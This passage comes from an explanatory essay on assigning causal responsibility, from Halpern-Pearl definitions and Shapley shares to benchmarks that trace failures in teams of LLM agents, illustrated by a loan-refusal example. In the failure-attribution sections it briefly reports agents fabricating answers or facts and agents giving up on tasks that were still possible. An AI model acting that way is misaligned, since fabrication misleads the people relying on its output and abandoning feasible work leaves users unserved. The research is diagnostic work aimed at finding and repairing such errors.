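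Halpern argues that it is not circular to define causes with a model that already contains causal information, because the model's equations describe the effects of interventions in general, whereas an "actual cause" is a particular event that brought about another. People can agree on how the lender's system works and still disagree about what caused this refusal.

### Where the but-for test fails

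The but-for test counts an event as a cause only if the outcome would not have happened without it. In the usual counterexample, two children, Suzy and Billy, both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's aim is just as good, so the bottle would have shattered even if Suzy hadn't thrown. The test therefore implies that Suzy's throw was not a cause, even though her rock broke the bottle.

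The test also fails for lopsided votes. If a candidate wins by 11 votes to 0, no single vote made a difference, so nobody seems to have caused the victory. Thompson dealt with interchangeable officials by imagining that the other sufficient acts had not happened, and the computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl turned a similar idea into a formal definition.

### The Halpern-Pearl definition

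An event is an actual cause of an outcome, on this definition, if it meets three conditions:

1. The event and the outcome both happened.
2. There is some permitted way of setting the other variables under which the outcome depends on the event.
3. The cause contains nothing superfluous. Without this condition, dropping a lit cigarette and sneezing would together count as a cause of a fire.

Most of the difficulty is in deciding which settings the second condition should permit. *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern, 2015) compares the three versions.

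The original 2001 version lets us imagine that other people acted differently. If Billy hadn't thrown, the bottle would have shattered only if Suzy threw, so her throw is a cause. But the same reasoning would make Billy's throw a cause, since we can also imagine that Suzy didn't throw. Halpern and Pearl therefore add two variables, for whether each rock hits the bottle. They also require that, with the candidate cause in place, the outcome still occurs even if we return any of the intermediate variables to their actual values. Billy's throw doesn't meet this requirement. Suppose he throws and Suzy doesn't. If we return "Billy's rock hits" to its actual value of "no", the bottle survives.

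A second counterexample led to the 2005 version. One person loads a gun for a second, who doesn't shoot. A third person loads and fires a different gun, killing a prisoner. The original version counts the first person's loading as a cause of death because it lets us imagine that the second person shot and the third didn't. The 2005 version requires the outcome to occur even if we make only part of the imagined change. If the third person doesn't shoot and the second still doesn't either, the prisoner lives, so loading the unused gun is no longer a cause.

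In the 2015 version, Halpern simplified the definition by letting us hold other variables only at their actual values. Billy's rock did not hit the bottle. If we hold that fact constant and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause. No fact we could hold constant would make the outcome depend on Billy's throw.

The 2015 version treats redundant causes differently from the two older versions. Suppose lightning and an arsonist's match both start a forest fire, and either would have been enough. Each is a cause under the older versions, but under the 2015 version only the two together are a cause, and each is "part of a cause". In the 11–0 vote, any six voters together form a cause, because six switched votes would have reversed the result.

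Halpern knows of no convincing argument that any definition of causation is the right one and hopes only to show that this one is useful. The choice among the three versions of the definition matters less when a single event passes the but-for test, because Halpern proves that such an event is a cause under all three.

### Degree of responsibility

A voter in an 11–0 election and a voter in a 6–5 election can both be causes of the result, but the second seems to have mattered more. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, measure this difference with a degree of responsibility from 0 to 1. The degree is 0 for an agent who is not a cause and 1/(1 + k) for an agent who is, where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make the outcome depend on that agent.

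In an 11–0 vote, five voters must switch sides, making it 6–5, before each remaining supporter is decisive. k is therefore 5, and each voter's degree is 1/6. In a 1001–0 vote, each voter's degree is 1/501. In a 6–5 vote, each of the six majority voters is already decisive, so k is 0 and their degree is 1, while the five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

These degrees don't have to add up to 1, and in the 6–5 election they add up to 6, so a court can't use them as shares to divide damages.

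In Halpern's example of unequal contributions, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. The table applies the formula to three possible lethal amounts, using the older versions of the definition.

| Amount that kills the fish | Company A's degree | Company B's degree |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | 1 | 1 |
| 80 kg | 1 | 0 if A's only options were 0 and 100 kg; 1/2 if A could have dumped, say, 50 kg |
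| 50 kg | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The middle row is odd because B's responsibility depends on an amount that A never dumped. Under the 2015 version, B is not a cause in this row. Halpern notes that the law would typically count B as a contributor, but does not settle which answer is right.

The formula also ignores how many votes each voter controls. Suppose one voter controls a block of 8 votes and another a block of 3, both support the winner, and either may split their block. The first voter's degree is 1 and the second's is 1/2. If the first voter had 1,000 votes and the second had only one, the second's degree would still be 1/2. Halpern considers giving voters weights, or counting how many of the possible changes would make someone decisive. Counting would give the voter with 3 votes a degree of 3/8, because three of the eight ways in which the larger voter could have voted differently make the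 smaller one decisive. Halpern calls the original formula "admittedly a naive definition" and suggests that different applications may need different variants.

Engineers can use the same number to look for weak points. A component with a degree of 1 is critical to the outcome, so Chockler and Halpern recommend that no component in a fault-tolerant system have a high degree. Suppose the lender has two clerks review every draft and approves a loan only if both agree. If both release the mistaken refusal, each has a degree of 1/2, because one clerk's reversal would have led to an approval only if the other had also reversed it. The second review doesn't lower the retrieval agent's degree, which is still 1, because with the right record both clerks would have received a draft approval and released it.

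### Blame and what the agent knew

The degree of responsibility does not depend on what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected to bear, given its beliefs. To calculate it, we list the situations the agent considers possible, work out its responsibility in each, and average the results, weighting each by how likely the agent thinks that situation is.

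Ten marksmen in a firing squad shoot a prisoner. One rifle holds a live bullet and the others hold blanks, but nobody knows which one is live. The marksman with the bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10. A marksman who is wrongly certain of having the live bullet has a degree of blame of 1 and a degree of responsibility of 0.

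An agent's degree of blame depends on which beliefs we use. Suppose a doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure a drug that kills the patient. If the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous, the degree of blame is 0. But a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have read the literature and checked the patient's blood pressure, and the blame is high relative to what the doctor would then have known. We could also use what the doctor believed after the death. Chockler and Halpern note that different legal theories have used all three sets of beliefs, and their definition works with any of them.

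If the clerk in the loan example believes that one refusal in a hundred rests on the wrong record, the clerk's degree of blame for wrongly refusing this applicant is 0.01. If the clerk should have noticed the mistake by comparing the record with the applicant's date of birth on the screen, the degree of blame is 1. The choice between these numbers lies outside the calculation and depends on what the lender could fairly expect of its clerks. Chockler and Halpern also leave out intentions and the alternatives open to the agent, both of which matter to moral blame.

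### Agents that act over several steps

In these examples everyone acts once, but teams of people or programs usually act repeatedly, and each member sees only part of the situation. Researchers often model such teams as decentralised partially observable Markov decision processes, or Dec-POMDPs. At each step the world is in some state, and every agent receives its own, possibly incomplete, observation of it. In a card game played in pairs, for example, each player sees their own hand but not their partner's. The agent updates its information state, which is whatever it remembers and uses to decide, and then chooses an action according to its policy. The agents' actions and chance determine the next state.

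A Dec-POMDP gives the probability of each next state but not what would have happened in one particular game if a player had chosen another card. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) solve this by turning the process into a structural causal model. They replace each probability with a fixed equation that has a random noise variable as one of its inputs. The noise values in a given game are its context. To see the effect of a different card, they replay the game with the same noise and that one card changed. Several models can fit the same probabilities but give different replays, so the modeller must choose between them.

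Triantafyllou and colleagues then show that the existing definitions of cause go wrong when one action depends on an earlier one. In their first example, an assassin has two chances to poison a victim's water and always takes them unless the water is already poisoned. The assassin therefore poisons it at the first chance and does nothing at the second. If we undo only the first act, the assassin will use the second chance, and the victim still dies. The but-for test therefore counts poisoning the water and then *not* poisoning it as a joint cause of death.

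In the second example, a bodyguard puts an antidote in either the victim's water or wine. An assassin watches and poisons the other drink. The bodyguard chooses the water, the assassin poisons the wine, and the victim dies. The 2015 definition allows us to hold the poison in the wine constant. Moving the antidote to the wine would then have saved the victim, so the bodyguard's choice counts as a cause of death. But if the bodyguard had chosen the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water, so the bodyguard had no control over the outcome.

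The new definition starts with the smallest sets of changes that would have prevented the outcome, then divides each set into causes and the conditions under which they operate. An action counts as a cause only if the agent would have had the same information when choosing it in the replay as it had in reality. In the first example, only the first poisoning is a cause, because undoing it alters what the assassin knows at the second chance. In the second example, only the assassin's act is a cause, because changing that act alone would have saved the victim.

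Triantafyllou and colleagues also close a loophole in Chockler and Halpern's degree of responsibility, under which agents could reduce their responsibility by planning to do more harm. Under Chockler and Halpern's formula, an assassin with no backup plan has a degree of 1, but one who would have tried again has a degree of 1/2, because preventing the death takes two changes. Triantafyllou and colleagues stop counting an agent's own further misdeeds in its favour, so both assassins get 1.

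### What the simulations found

Triantafyllou and colleagues tested the definitions on a team version of the card game Goofspiel, in which players bid cards from their hands for a series of prizes. Two agents with fixed rules of play faced two opponents who played partly at random. For each hand size from four to eight cards, the researchers took 50 games that the agents failed to win and searched for the actions that caused the failure.

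With six cards each, the two agents took twelve actions per game. In at least half of these games, the 2015 definition wrongly counted two or more actions as parts of causes, although the agent would have had different information when choosing them, and the but-for test wrongly counted three or more. The largest combined change in the agents' degrees of responsibility from correcting such errors in any game was 50% to 112%, depending on the formula. Typical changes were smaller.

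These games have no independent right answer, so the simulations show only how often the definitions disagree. The case for the new definition relies on the poisoning examples. Even with that definition, the result depends on what one counts. In one drawn game with five cards each, the researchers found 19 different combinations of changes that would have turned the draw into a win. The first agent bore more of the responsibility when the researchers counted only distinct causes. The balance shifted to the second agent as the researchers also counted the alternative cards each agent could have played and the conditions under which those cards would have worked.

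The calculation also takes a lot of computation, because the number of combinations grows very quickly with the length of the game. Halpern proves that even deciding whether a single event is a cause under the 2015 definition is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2023) presents a search that tries promising combinations first and skips any that contain a cause already found. For the card game Euchre with ten cards each, checking every combination in one game could take more than 10 billion simulated steps. The search found the exact degrees of responsibility in at most 420,000 steps.

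A faster search doesn't make up for missing information. The 2022 experiments assumed that the investigator knew every agent's policy and all the noise values. When Triantafyllou and Radanovic dropped the assumption about noise, they had to guess the values from the record of the game, and they averaged the results of ten guesses. In the largest games they tested this way, more than three quarters of the runs came within 0.25 of the correct degrees, which is a large margin on a scale from 0 to 1. They conclude that even unlimited computing power may not remove this error. An investigator with only a trace has the same problem whenever chance affected what the agents did.

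### Shapley shares and the two cars

Researchers often use the Shapley value from game theory to divide responsibility among agents. We imagine the agents joining a group one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each agent changes the result when it joins. An agent's share is the average change it makes over all the orders.

*Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (Mu and Najib, 2026) applies this to two self-driving cars approaching a junction in snow. They crash unless at least one stops. A car that brakes may still fail to stop, with probability 0.2 for the first car and 0.6 for the second. In fact neither brakes, and they crash.

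Mu and Najib give each group of cars a value, which is the probability of a crash if the cars in the group behave as they did and any others do their best to avoid one:

- With both cars in the group, neither brakes, so the value is 1.
- With only the first car in the group, the second brakes and fails to stop with probability 0.6.
- With only the second car in the group, the first brakes and fails to stop with probability 0.2.
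- With neither in the group, both brake, and both fail to stop with probability 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12.

| Order of joining | Change from the first car | Change from the second car |
|---|---|---|
| First car, then second | 0.6 − 0.12 = 0.48 | 1 − 0.6 = 0.4 |
| Second car, then first | 1 − 0.2 = 0.8 | 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08 |
| Average (share) | 0.64 | 0.24 |

The shares add up to 0.88. The missing 0.12 is the risk of a crash that would have remained if both cars had braked, so Mu and Najib attribute it to neither car. They prove that the shares always add up to the avoidable part of the risk, that agents who contribute equally get equal shares, and that an agent who contributes nothing gets a share of zero.

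The first car bears more because it gave up a better chance of preventing the crash. Across the possible road conditions, there is a 0.48 chance that only the first car could have stopped, a 0.08 chance that only the second could have, and a 0.32 chance that either could have. If we assign each car the probability that it alone could have stopped, plus half of the 0.32, the first car again gets 0.64 and the second 0.24.

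This seems fair if the cars' abilities are given, but not if the second car stops badly because its owner neglected the tyres. If good tyres gave the second car the same 0.2 chance of failure as the first, each car's share would be 0.48. The neglect therefore halves the second car's share and raises the first car's. A modeller can correct this by including tyre maintenance as an earlier choice, but has to know that the maintenance matters.

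### How the modeller's choices affect the result

Events outside the model can't be causes, and the tyres are one example of this general problem. Halpern illustrates it with a hospital where a doctor forgets to treat a patient. If the model includes only that doctor, the omission is the cause of the patient's continued illness. But the hospital has 99 other doctors, none of whom treated the patient either, and if the model includes them, their omissions are causes too.

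The obvious reply is that treating this patient wasn't their job. That reply depends on information about what is normal, which the equations don't include. In another of Halpern's examples, a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee, but the assassin has reconsidered and never adds the poison. Few people would say that the antidote caused the victim to survive. Yet the equations are the same as for the forest fire, because either the antidote or the lack of poison is enough for survival. A definition that uses only the equations therefore can't treat the two cases differently.

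Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, therefore combined the definition with a theory of what is typical. Halpern and Hitchcock (2013), in *Graded Causation and Defaults*, developed this into an account that ranks some causes above others. They consider only alternatives that are at least as normal as what happened. This includes a world in which the assigned doctor treats the patient, but not one in which an unassigned doctor does. *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) ranks causes by how normal the alternative is. Suppose a professor and an administrative assistant each take one of the last two pens from a desk, and the rules forbid only the professor from doing so. The professor's act ranks higher, because it would have been more normal for the professor to leave the pen than for the assistant to.

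This gives the modeller a lot of freedom. As Halpern admits, a modeller can deny that anything is a cause by treating every relevant alternative as abnormal. Statistics, moral rules and agreed conventions limit what can be treated as normal, but they can conflict. If most clerks release drafts without looking, careless release is statistically normal even though the lender's manual forbids it. Halpern considers the definition useful because it turns disputes about causes into disputes about models. This advantage depends on both sides being able to inspect the model, and is much smaller when the lender writes it and the applicant never sees it.

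Shapley shares also depend on what we assume about agents outside the group. Mu and Najib assume that these agents try to prevent the harm. If we assume that a car outside the group brakes only half the time, the shares fall from 0.64 and 0.24 to 0.36 and 0.16. If we assume it never brakes, both shares are 0. Mu and Najib's assumption suits drivers, who have a duty to avoid crashes, better than it suits a team of programs in which some can't recognise the harm.

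### Four causes of one refusal

In the loan example, a different action by any of the four contributors would have led to an approval. The table also shows whether that action would have been more normal than what happened.

| Contributor | Action that would have led to approval | Degree of responsibility | More normal than what happened? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval agent | Attach the applicant's own record | 1 | Yes |
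| Scoring model | Return at least 600 for the namesake's record | 1 | No, the score would be wrong |
| Orchestrating agent | Draft an approval despite a score of 430 | 1 | No, this would break the board's rule |
| Clerk | Reverse the draft | 1 | Only if clerks are supposed to catch such mistakes |

All four are but-for causes with a degree of 1, so causation alone does not show who took the decision. The board also has a degree of 1, because a cut-off of 430 would have let the application through.

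Shapley shares don't distinguish between the contributors either. The refusal is certain only if all four act as they did, because any one of them could have prevented it, so each gets a share of 1/4. If we count the board as a fifth contributor, each share falls to 1/5. If we decide that the scoring model and the orchestrating agent could only follow their rules, the retrieval agent and the clerk get 1/2 each. A lender could therefore reduce the clerk's share, or any other, by counting more parts of the system as contributors.

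Judgements about what is normal show that the retrieval agent, and perhaps the clerk, departed from what was expected, but they don't show who took the decision. In Bergstra's sense the clerk took it, whether or not checking records was part of the job.

The clerk's state of mind could also change who counts as a cause. Halpern describes a legal doctrine under which an earlier careless act can stop counting as a cause when a later agent acts deliberately. If Anne negligently spills petrol and Bob carelessly drops a cigarette in it, Anne is a cause of the fire, but if Bob drops it maliciously, she is not legally a cause. By the same reasoning, if the clerk noticed the wrong date of birth and released the refusal out of spite, the clerk would be a cause of the refusal and whoever configured the retrieval agent would not.

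## Experiments on tracing failures in teams of AI agents

To use the causal models in the last section, an investigator must know how each part of a system responds to its inputs. But an engineer whose team of AI agents has failed usually has only the trace. Since 2025, researchers have collected failed runs, labelled each one with the agent and step at fault, and tested whether language models can identify both.

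The failures are mostly ordinary ones, in which an orchestrating agent plans the work, other agents search the web or write code, and the team gives a wrong answer. Finding the cause is slow even for specialists. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that they needed about half an hour for a run of roughly 33 steps.

### The decisive error

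Most of this research looks for the decisive error, which is the agent and step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, define it formally. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. For each step i of a failed run, imagine correcting the action at that step and letting the rest of the run unfold from there. The step is a decisive error if Z is 0 for the new run. If several steps qualify, the label goes to the earliest:

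i* = min { i : Z(run corrected at step i) = 0 }

The agent that acted at step i* is the responsible agent.

This is the but-for test with a tie-break. In the loan example, the only mistakes to correct are the retrieval agent's and perhaps the clerk's, so the label goes to the retrieval agent, which acted first. The tie-break is convenient for engineers, since fixing the first error keeps bad material out of every later step, but an earlier cause isn't more of a cause than a later one. The answer also has to be a step in the trace, which starts when the application arrives, so neither the board nor whoever configured the retrieval agent can be labelled responsible.

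When no single correction would have rescued the run, *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) selects the step whose correction would have reduced the failure most. In one of the paper's examples, three agents had to find the character missing from a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. At step 8, the browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. The orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and at step 12 a third agent made up a solution. The team answered "k", but the missing character was a backtick.

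Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to step 12, because correcting step 8 or 9 would have helped but not fully resolved it. They estimate the effect of a correction by having a language model simulate the corrected run and measuring how similar the resulting answer is to the right one. It is hard to say what would count as partial success when the answer is a single character.

### Who&When

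The first benchmark (standard set of test cases) for this task was Who&When, released in 2025. It contains 184 failed runs. Experts agreed on the responsible agent and the decisive step in each run over several rounds of labelling. CaptainAgent, a system that assembles a new team for each task, produced 126 of the runs. The other 58 come from hand-crafted systems such as Magentic-One, in which an orchestrator directs a fixed team. Wang and colleagues report that runs averaged 8.7 steps for the generated teams and 51.6 for the hand-crafted ones.

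The benchmark came with three simple ways of using a language model as the tracer. The model can read the whole trace at once, read it step by step and stop at the step it picks as the error, or repeatedly choose which half of the remaining trace contains the error. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (Naagarajan and Streif, 2026) gives the original step accuracies as 25.5% and 8.8% on the two sets of runs. The results are worse when the tracer doesn't know the right answer to the team's task. In the comparison by Liao and colleagues, all three methods found fewer of the decisive steps in the generated runs than random guessing did.

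Models are much better at naming the agent that caused a failure than the step that caused it, partly because a team has only a few agents, while one agent may act dozens of times. A model can therefore name the right agent even if it misunderstands what went wrong.

### What full traces add

*Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) argues that the Who&When logs omit information that engineers normally have. The logs contain what each agent wrote, but not the exact instructions and messages it received. The paper estimates that this makes at least 21% of the 184 failures impossible to attribute reliably.

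Chen and colleagues' own benchmark, TraceElephant, records inputs as well as outputs and the system's design. It also includes a copy of the system that researchers can rerun. It contains 220 failures: 85 from CaptainAgent, 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent, a single agent that repairs software. Chen and colleagues treat SWE-Agent's functions, such as planning and tool use, as separate components.

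Three experienced developers labelled the failures, working independently at first. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance, was 0.72 for their initial answers on the agent and 0.64 for those on the step. They then discussed uncertain cases until they all agreed. According to the paper, the developers divided the runs evenly among themselves in the first round, so it is unclear how many runs the agreement figures cover.

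The best method that only read the trace let a model look up the input and output of any step. When the model was given the correct answer to the task or told whether the software tests had passed, it identified the right agent in 65.9% of failures and the right step in 30.3%. Without that information, accuracy fell to 59.1% for agents and 26.1% for steps.

Hiding the inputs and the system's design lowered accuracy in identifying the responsible agent from 66% to 54%, and the responsible step from 30% to 17%. The paper's headline figure, that full traces improve accuracy by "up to 76%", is the relative gain from 17% to 30%. Step accuracy fell more because outputs alone don't show whether an agent introduced an error or received it as input.

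Even a detailed trace can leave out the part that failed. When an agent calls a tool, other software carries the call and may alter it. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) reports that a model reading the whole trace attributed 97 of 102 failures to the agent's language model. A method that checked the path of each call agreed much more closely with the reference labels (kappa 0.77, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

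Chen and colleagues also tried re-running the system. Their tracer proposes up to three suspect steps, replays the run up to each one, changes the input so that the agent avoids the suspected mistake, and checks the next three steps. This raised accuracy only slightly, from 30.3% to 33.3% for identifying the step and from 65.9% to 66.7% for identifying the agent. Three steps are too few to show whether the run would have succeeded, but they stopped there because many of these systems can fail later even after a good correction. If so, some failures may have no decisive error in the Who&When sense.

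Early mistakes were the hardest to find in Magentic-One. Step accuracy was 8% when the labelled step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. A bad plan may look reasonable until the team has acted on it for a while.

### The earliest error or the missed recovery

TraceElephant also differs from Who&When in what counts as the right answer. Suppose an agent invents a fact, and two steps later a verifier whose job is to detect such inventions lets it through. Under the Who&When rule, the first agent is responsible, because correcting its error would have saved the run. Chen and colleagues hold the verifier responsible, because they consider an error recoverable while a later component has the explicit job of catching it. The decisive step for them is the one where that component fails to catch it.

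Their formal definition is slightly different and makes the decisive step the first one after which every possible continuation fails. This resembles the seeing-to-it test, which identifies who made the outcome unavoidable, and it doesn't take anyone's job into account. The difference matters when someone has the power to fix a mistake but no duty to look for it, as three versions of the loan example show.

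| Version of the case | Earliest correctable error | Missed duty to recover | Failure becomes inevitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk must check that the record is the applicant's | Retrieval agent | Clerk | Clerk |
| The clerk may reverse any draft but only has to check its wording | Retrieval agent | Retrieval agent | Clerk |
| There is no clerk, and letters go out automatically | Retrieval agent | Retrieval agent | Retrieval agent |

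If checking records is part of the clerk's job, the two benchmarks' rules give opposite answers even though nobody disputes the facts. A tracer that always chose the retrieval agent in such cases would be 100% accurate under one rule and 0% accurate under the other.

The choice of rule should depend on what the lender wants to fix. The earliest-error rule identifies the name-matching error, which needs repair whether or not anyone checks the results. The missed-recovery rule identifies the safeguard that didn't work. Either rule can mislead a lender that uses it to keep statistics. The earliest-error rule never counts a clerk who checks nothing as the cause of a failure. With the missed-recovery rule, adding an overworked clerk is enough to clear the retrieval agent's record, because the clerk takes the blame, as in other moral crumple zones.

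Neither rule was designed to find the decision taker. In the first version of the case, the missed-recovery rule agrees with Bergstra's definition only because the same person checks the record and releases the letter. If a program compared dates of birth before scoring and missed the mismatch, and the clerk only had to check the wording, the program would have missed the recovery, but the clerk would still have taken the decision.

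Researchers don't always distinguish between the two rules. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) uses labels from a successor to Who&When but describes the target as the step where failure becomes "unrecoverable", which is closer to the TraceElephant definition. The confusion may not affect many labels. Chen and colleagues found that failures in the two benchmarks have similar distributions across agents and steps, although nobody seems to have labelled the same runs under both rules.

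### Modelling how an error spreads

A failed run often contains several steps that look wrong. Some are harmless because another agent corrected them, and others only repeat an earlier mistake. Liao and colleagues designed a method called error-propagation modelling (EMFA) to separate these from the decisive error. It follows the earliest-error rule and has five stages:

1. **Find where the failure shows.** A language model lists what a successful answer would need, using only the task. It then searches the last five steps, from the end backward, for the team's final answer. If there isn't one, it starts from the last step.
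2. **Turn the log into a graph.** The model divides the run into subtasks and draws an arrow from each step to any later step that used its information.
3. **Follow the error.** The method traces the arrows backward from the visible failure to collect the steps that fed into it. The model then reads those steps in their original order and marks where an error began, spread, changed or disappeared. It separately looks for loops in which agents keep trying the same thing without progress.
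4. **Make a shortlist.** The model picks up to two candidates from the spreading errors, preferring the earliest one that nobody corrected, and up to two from the loops.
5. **Compare the candidates.** For each candidate, the model judges whether a minimal repair would have prevented the failure, and then chooses one.

In the loan refusal case, the method would trace back from the letter through the draft and the score to the record. It should identify the score and the draft as repeating an earlier error, but it would still need the applicant's date of birth to recognise that the error was in the record.

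The table shows the percentage of Who&When failures for which each method found the labelled agent or step without being given the correct answer to the task. CHIEF is an earlier method that also builds a graph of the run.

| Method | Agent, hand-crafted | Step, hand-crafted | Agent, generated | Step, generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 12.0 | 4.2 | 29.1 | 19.1 |
| Whole trace at once | 48.3 | 5.2 | 59.5 | 15.9 |
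| Step by step | 34.3 | 6.9 | 28.3 | 17.8 |
| CHIEF | 72.4 | 29.3 | 68.8 | 45.6 |
| EMFA | 74.1 | 32.8 | 66.7 | 50.0 |

EMFA is far better than chance and clearly better than the simple methods. Its lead over CHIEF is less certain, because on the hand-crafted systems the two methods differ by only two runs. EMFA scored 32.8% (19 of 58 runs) and CHIEF scored 29.3% (17 of 58).

Tracing how errors spread is essential to the method. Removing it cut step accuracy on the hand-crafted systems from 32.8% to 1.7%. Removing the search for loops cut step accuracy by less than two points on the hand-crafted systems, but from 50.0% to 33.3% on the generated systems.

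These results came from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Three newer open-weight models did worse with the same method, reaching step accuracies of about 40% on the generated systems. Wang and colleagues' method reached 53.2% on those systems with DeepSeek-R1 and 24.1% on the hand-crafted ones with GPT-5, but their tracer had access to the right answer to the task. Neither study tested the strongest models of late 2026, so current models may do better.

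### Checking the answer by re-running

EMFA's last stage relies on a model's judgment of what would have happened. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to this general approach, arguing that someone who only reads a finished transcript can't distinguish a cause of the failure from something that merely happened alongside it. They propose as a standard restoring the system to a saved point in the run, changing only the supposed cause, and letting the same agent continue.

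*Who&When Pro*, the successor to Who&When, creates failures whose cause is known. It replays a successful run exactly up to some step and inserts one error. It keeps the run only if it then fails, as *ReCast* (2026) explains. This produced 12,326 failures across 15 agent frameworks, far more than experts could label by hand. *AgenTracer* used replay and inserted faults to produce training data, and the small model trained on it outperformed much larger ones on Who&When by up to 18.18%.

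Inserted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. *CoEvo-RSI* leaves out the single-agent runs in *Who&When Pro* because tracers already get nearly all of them right. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that in one of the systems, inserting the error makes the agent's recorded reasoning stop at that point. A tracer could find the right step there by looking for the gap, without understanding the mistake. Inserting errors also favours the earliest-error rule, because the label goes to the inserted error even if a later agent should have caught it.

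Re-running a system from a saved state can also fail to reproduce the original run. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved 24 states of a test system whose tools failed at random, then continued from each one with a fixed program instead of a language model. The restored copies behaved differently from the original run in 9 of the 24 states when the tools failed 5% of the time, and in 20 states when they failed 20% of the time.

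Five copies restored from the same state always agreed with one another, so comparing copies wouldn't have revealed the problem. The snapshots hadn't saved the system's position in its sequence of random numbers, and every difference disappeared once they did. This illustrates the last section's requirement to replay a run with the same noise. The differences never changed the final result in this test, and Pakhomov and Nijkamp did not measure whether they would affect a language model's behaviour.

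The lender could re-run its programs with the right record, but it couldn't restore the clerk to the state they were in that morning, so someone would still have to judge what an attentive clerk would have done.

### Failures without a decisive step

Naagarajan and Streif looked for decisive steps in a setting where software can check the answer. A single agent serves simulated customers of an airline or a shop, and it succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. Replaying each failed run let them find the first database change that made the right state unreachable.

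Only 66 of 596 failures (11.1%) had a step that replay could confirm. In most of the others, the agent gave up or handed the customer to a human while the task was still possible. Naagarajan and Streif label these failures at the point where the agent gave up, which is normally near the end. As a result, a rule that always names the last step is right 67% to 96% of the time on their data, even though it ignores what happened in each step. On the failures with a step that replay could confirm, the rule's accuracy is close to chance.

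They therefore recommend reporting how much a tracer improves on the best rule that uses only position. The methods they tested did not improve on such a rule for failures where the agent gave up, though several published systems still clearly outperformed it on other data. The best positional rule differs between benchmarks. *Conformal Agent Error Attribution* (2026) reports, for instance, that decisive errors in Who&When tend to come early in the run. Random choice may therefore be too weak a comparison for EMFA.

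Teams can give up too, so the same difficulty probably affects them. It also affects the loan example, because the lender could still approve the loan the day after the letter went out. The clerk's release made the refusal inevitable only if we ignore what could happen after the trace ends.

### Several right answers

For their MP-Bench benchmark, In and colleagues asked three experts to mark every step they thought had caused the failure in each of 289 runs. Of the steps that at least one expert marked, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8%, and only one marked 56.1%. The experts often had different ideas of how the team of agents should have worked. For example, one expert might expect the agents to search the web first, while another would accept starting with code.

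MP-Bench ranks the steps by how many experts marked them, instead of choosing one right answer. A tracer scores up to 1 depending on how closely its ranking matches. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored 0.79 on generated systems and 0.44 on hand-crafted ones, compared with 0.31 and 0.13 for random rankings. In and colleagues conclude that models had seemed poor at tracing failures because earlier benchmarks accepted only one answer.

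The ranking score gives partial credit, so a higher score doesn't show that models can find the step an engineer needs to fix. The experts could mark as many steps as they liked, and some of their disagreement may be about how bad a step had to be before they marked it. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three annotators labelled the critical error in 486 failed runs. At least two of them agreed in 98.2% of the customer-service runs and 91.9% of the much longer software runs.

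People agree even more on broader questions. *Verifying the Verifiers* reports a kappa of 0.929 between people who sorted failures on a software benchmark into categories, such as a fault of the agent or a defect in the task. An automated judge that could run the code reached 0.833. Tracing is therefore more reliable for an organisation that only needs to know whether to repair the agent or the task than for one that needs to find the exact step.

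Other researchers allow several agents to be responsible. *VerifyMAS* (Qiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) uses benchmarks in which the right answer is a set of pairs, each consisting of an agent and a type of error. It measures success with F1, a score from 0 to 100 that penalises both missed and false answers. On one benchmark, Aegis-Bench, its best trained model could often identify the agents at fault, scoring 60, but seldom the type of error each had made, scoring about 12 on complete pairs.

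A less drastic approach keeps the single-step question but accepts more than one answer. *DeFA* (2026) notes that the official scoring for *Who&When Pro* does this for some runs. A tracer can also return a stretch of the trace instead of one step, as the conformal method does. *RecordRoute* (2026) describes its output as "calibrated error regions". An engineer would then have more steps to read but be less likely to miss the error.

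When experts disagree, accuracy means agreement with the label they eventually settled on. In 30.3% of TraceElephant failures, the tracer chose the step that three developers accepted after discussion. Some of its other answers may match one developer's initial choice, so they are not all equally wrong.

Accepting several answers makes the scoring fairer but can hide inconsistency. If both the retrieval agent and the clerk count as correct, a tracer that attributes identical refusals sometimes to one and sometimes to the other still gets full marks. The tracer would be more useful if it reported both steps and the rule that leads to each.

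Even a correct label does not establish blame. Wang and colleagues offer their method as a diagnostic aid and warn against using it to assign accountability automatically.

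## Experiments on whom people hold responsible

Engineers can use a rule to find the step to repair, but jurors, managers and customers usually assign blame without one. Psychologists have tested whether people's judgements match the formal measures anyway.

### Pivotal and critical players

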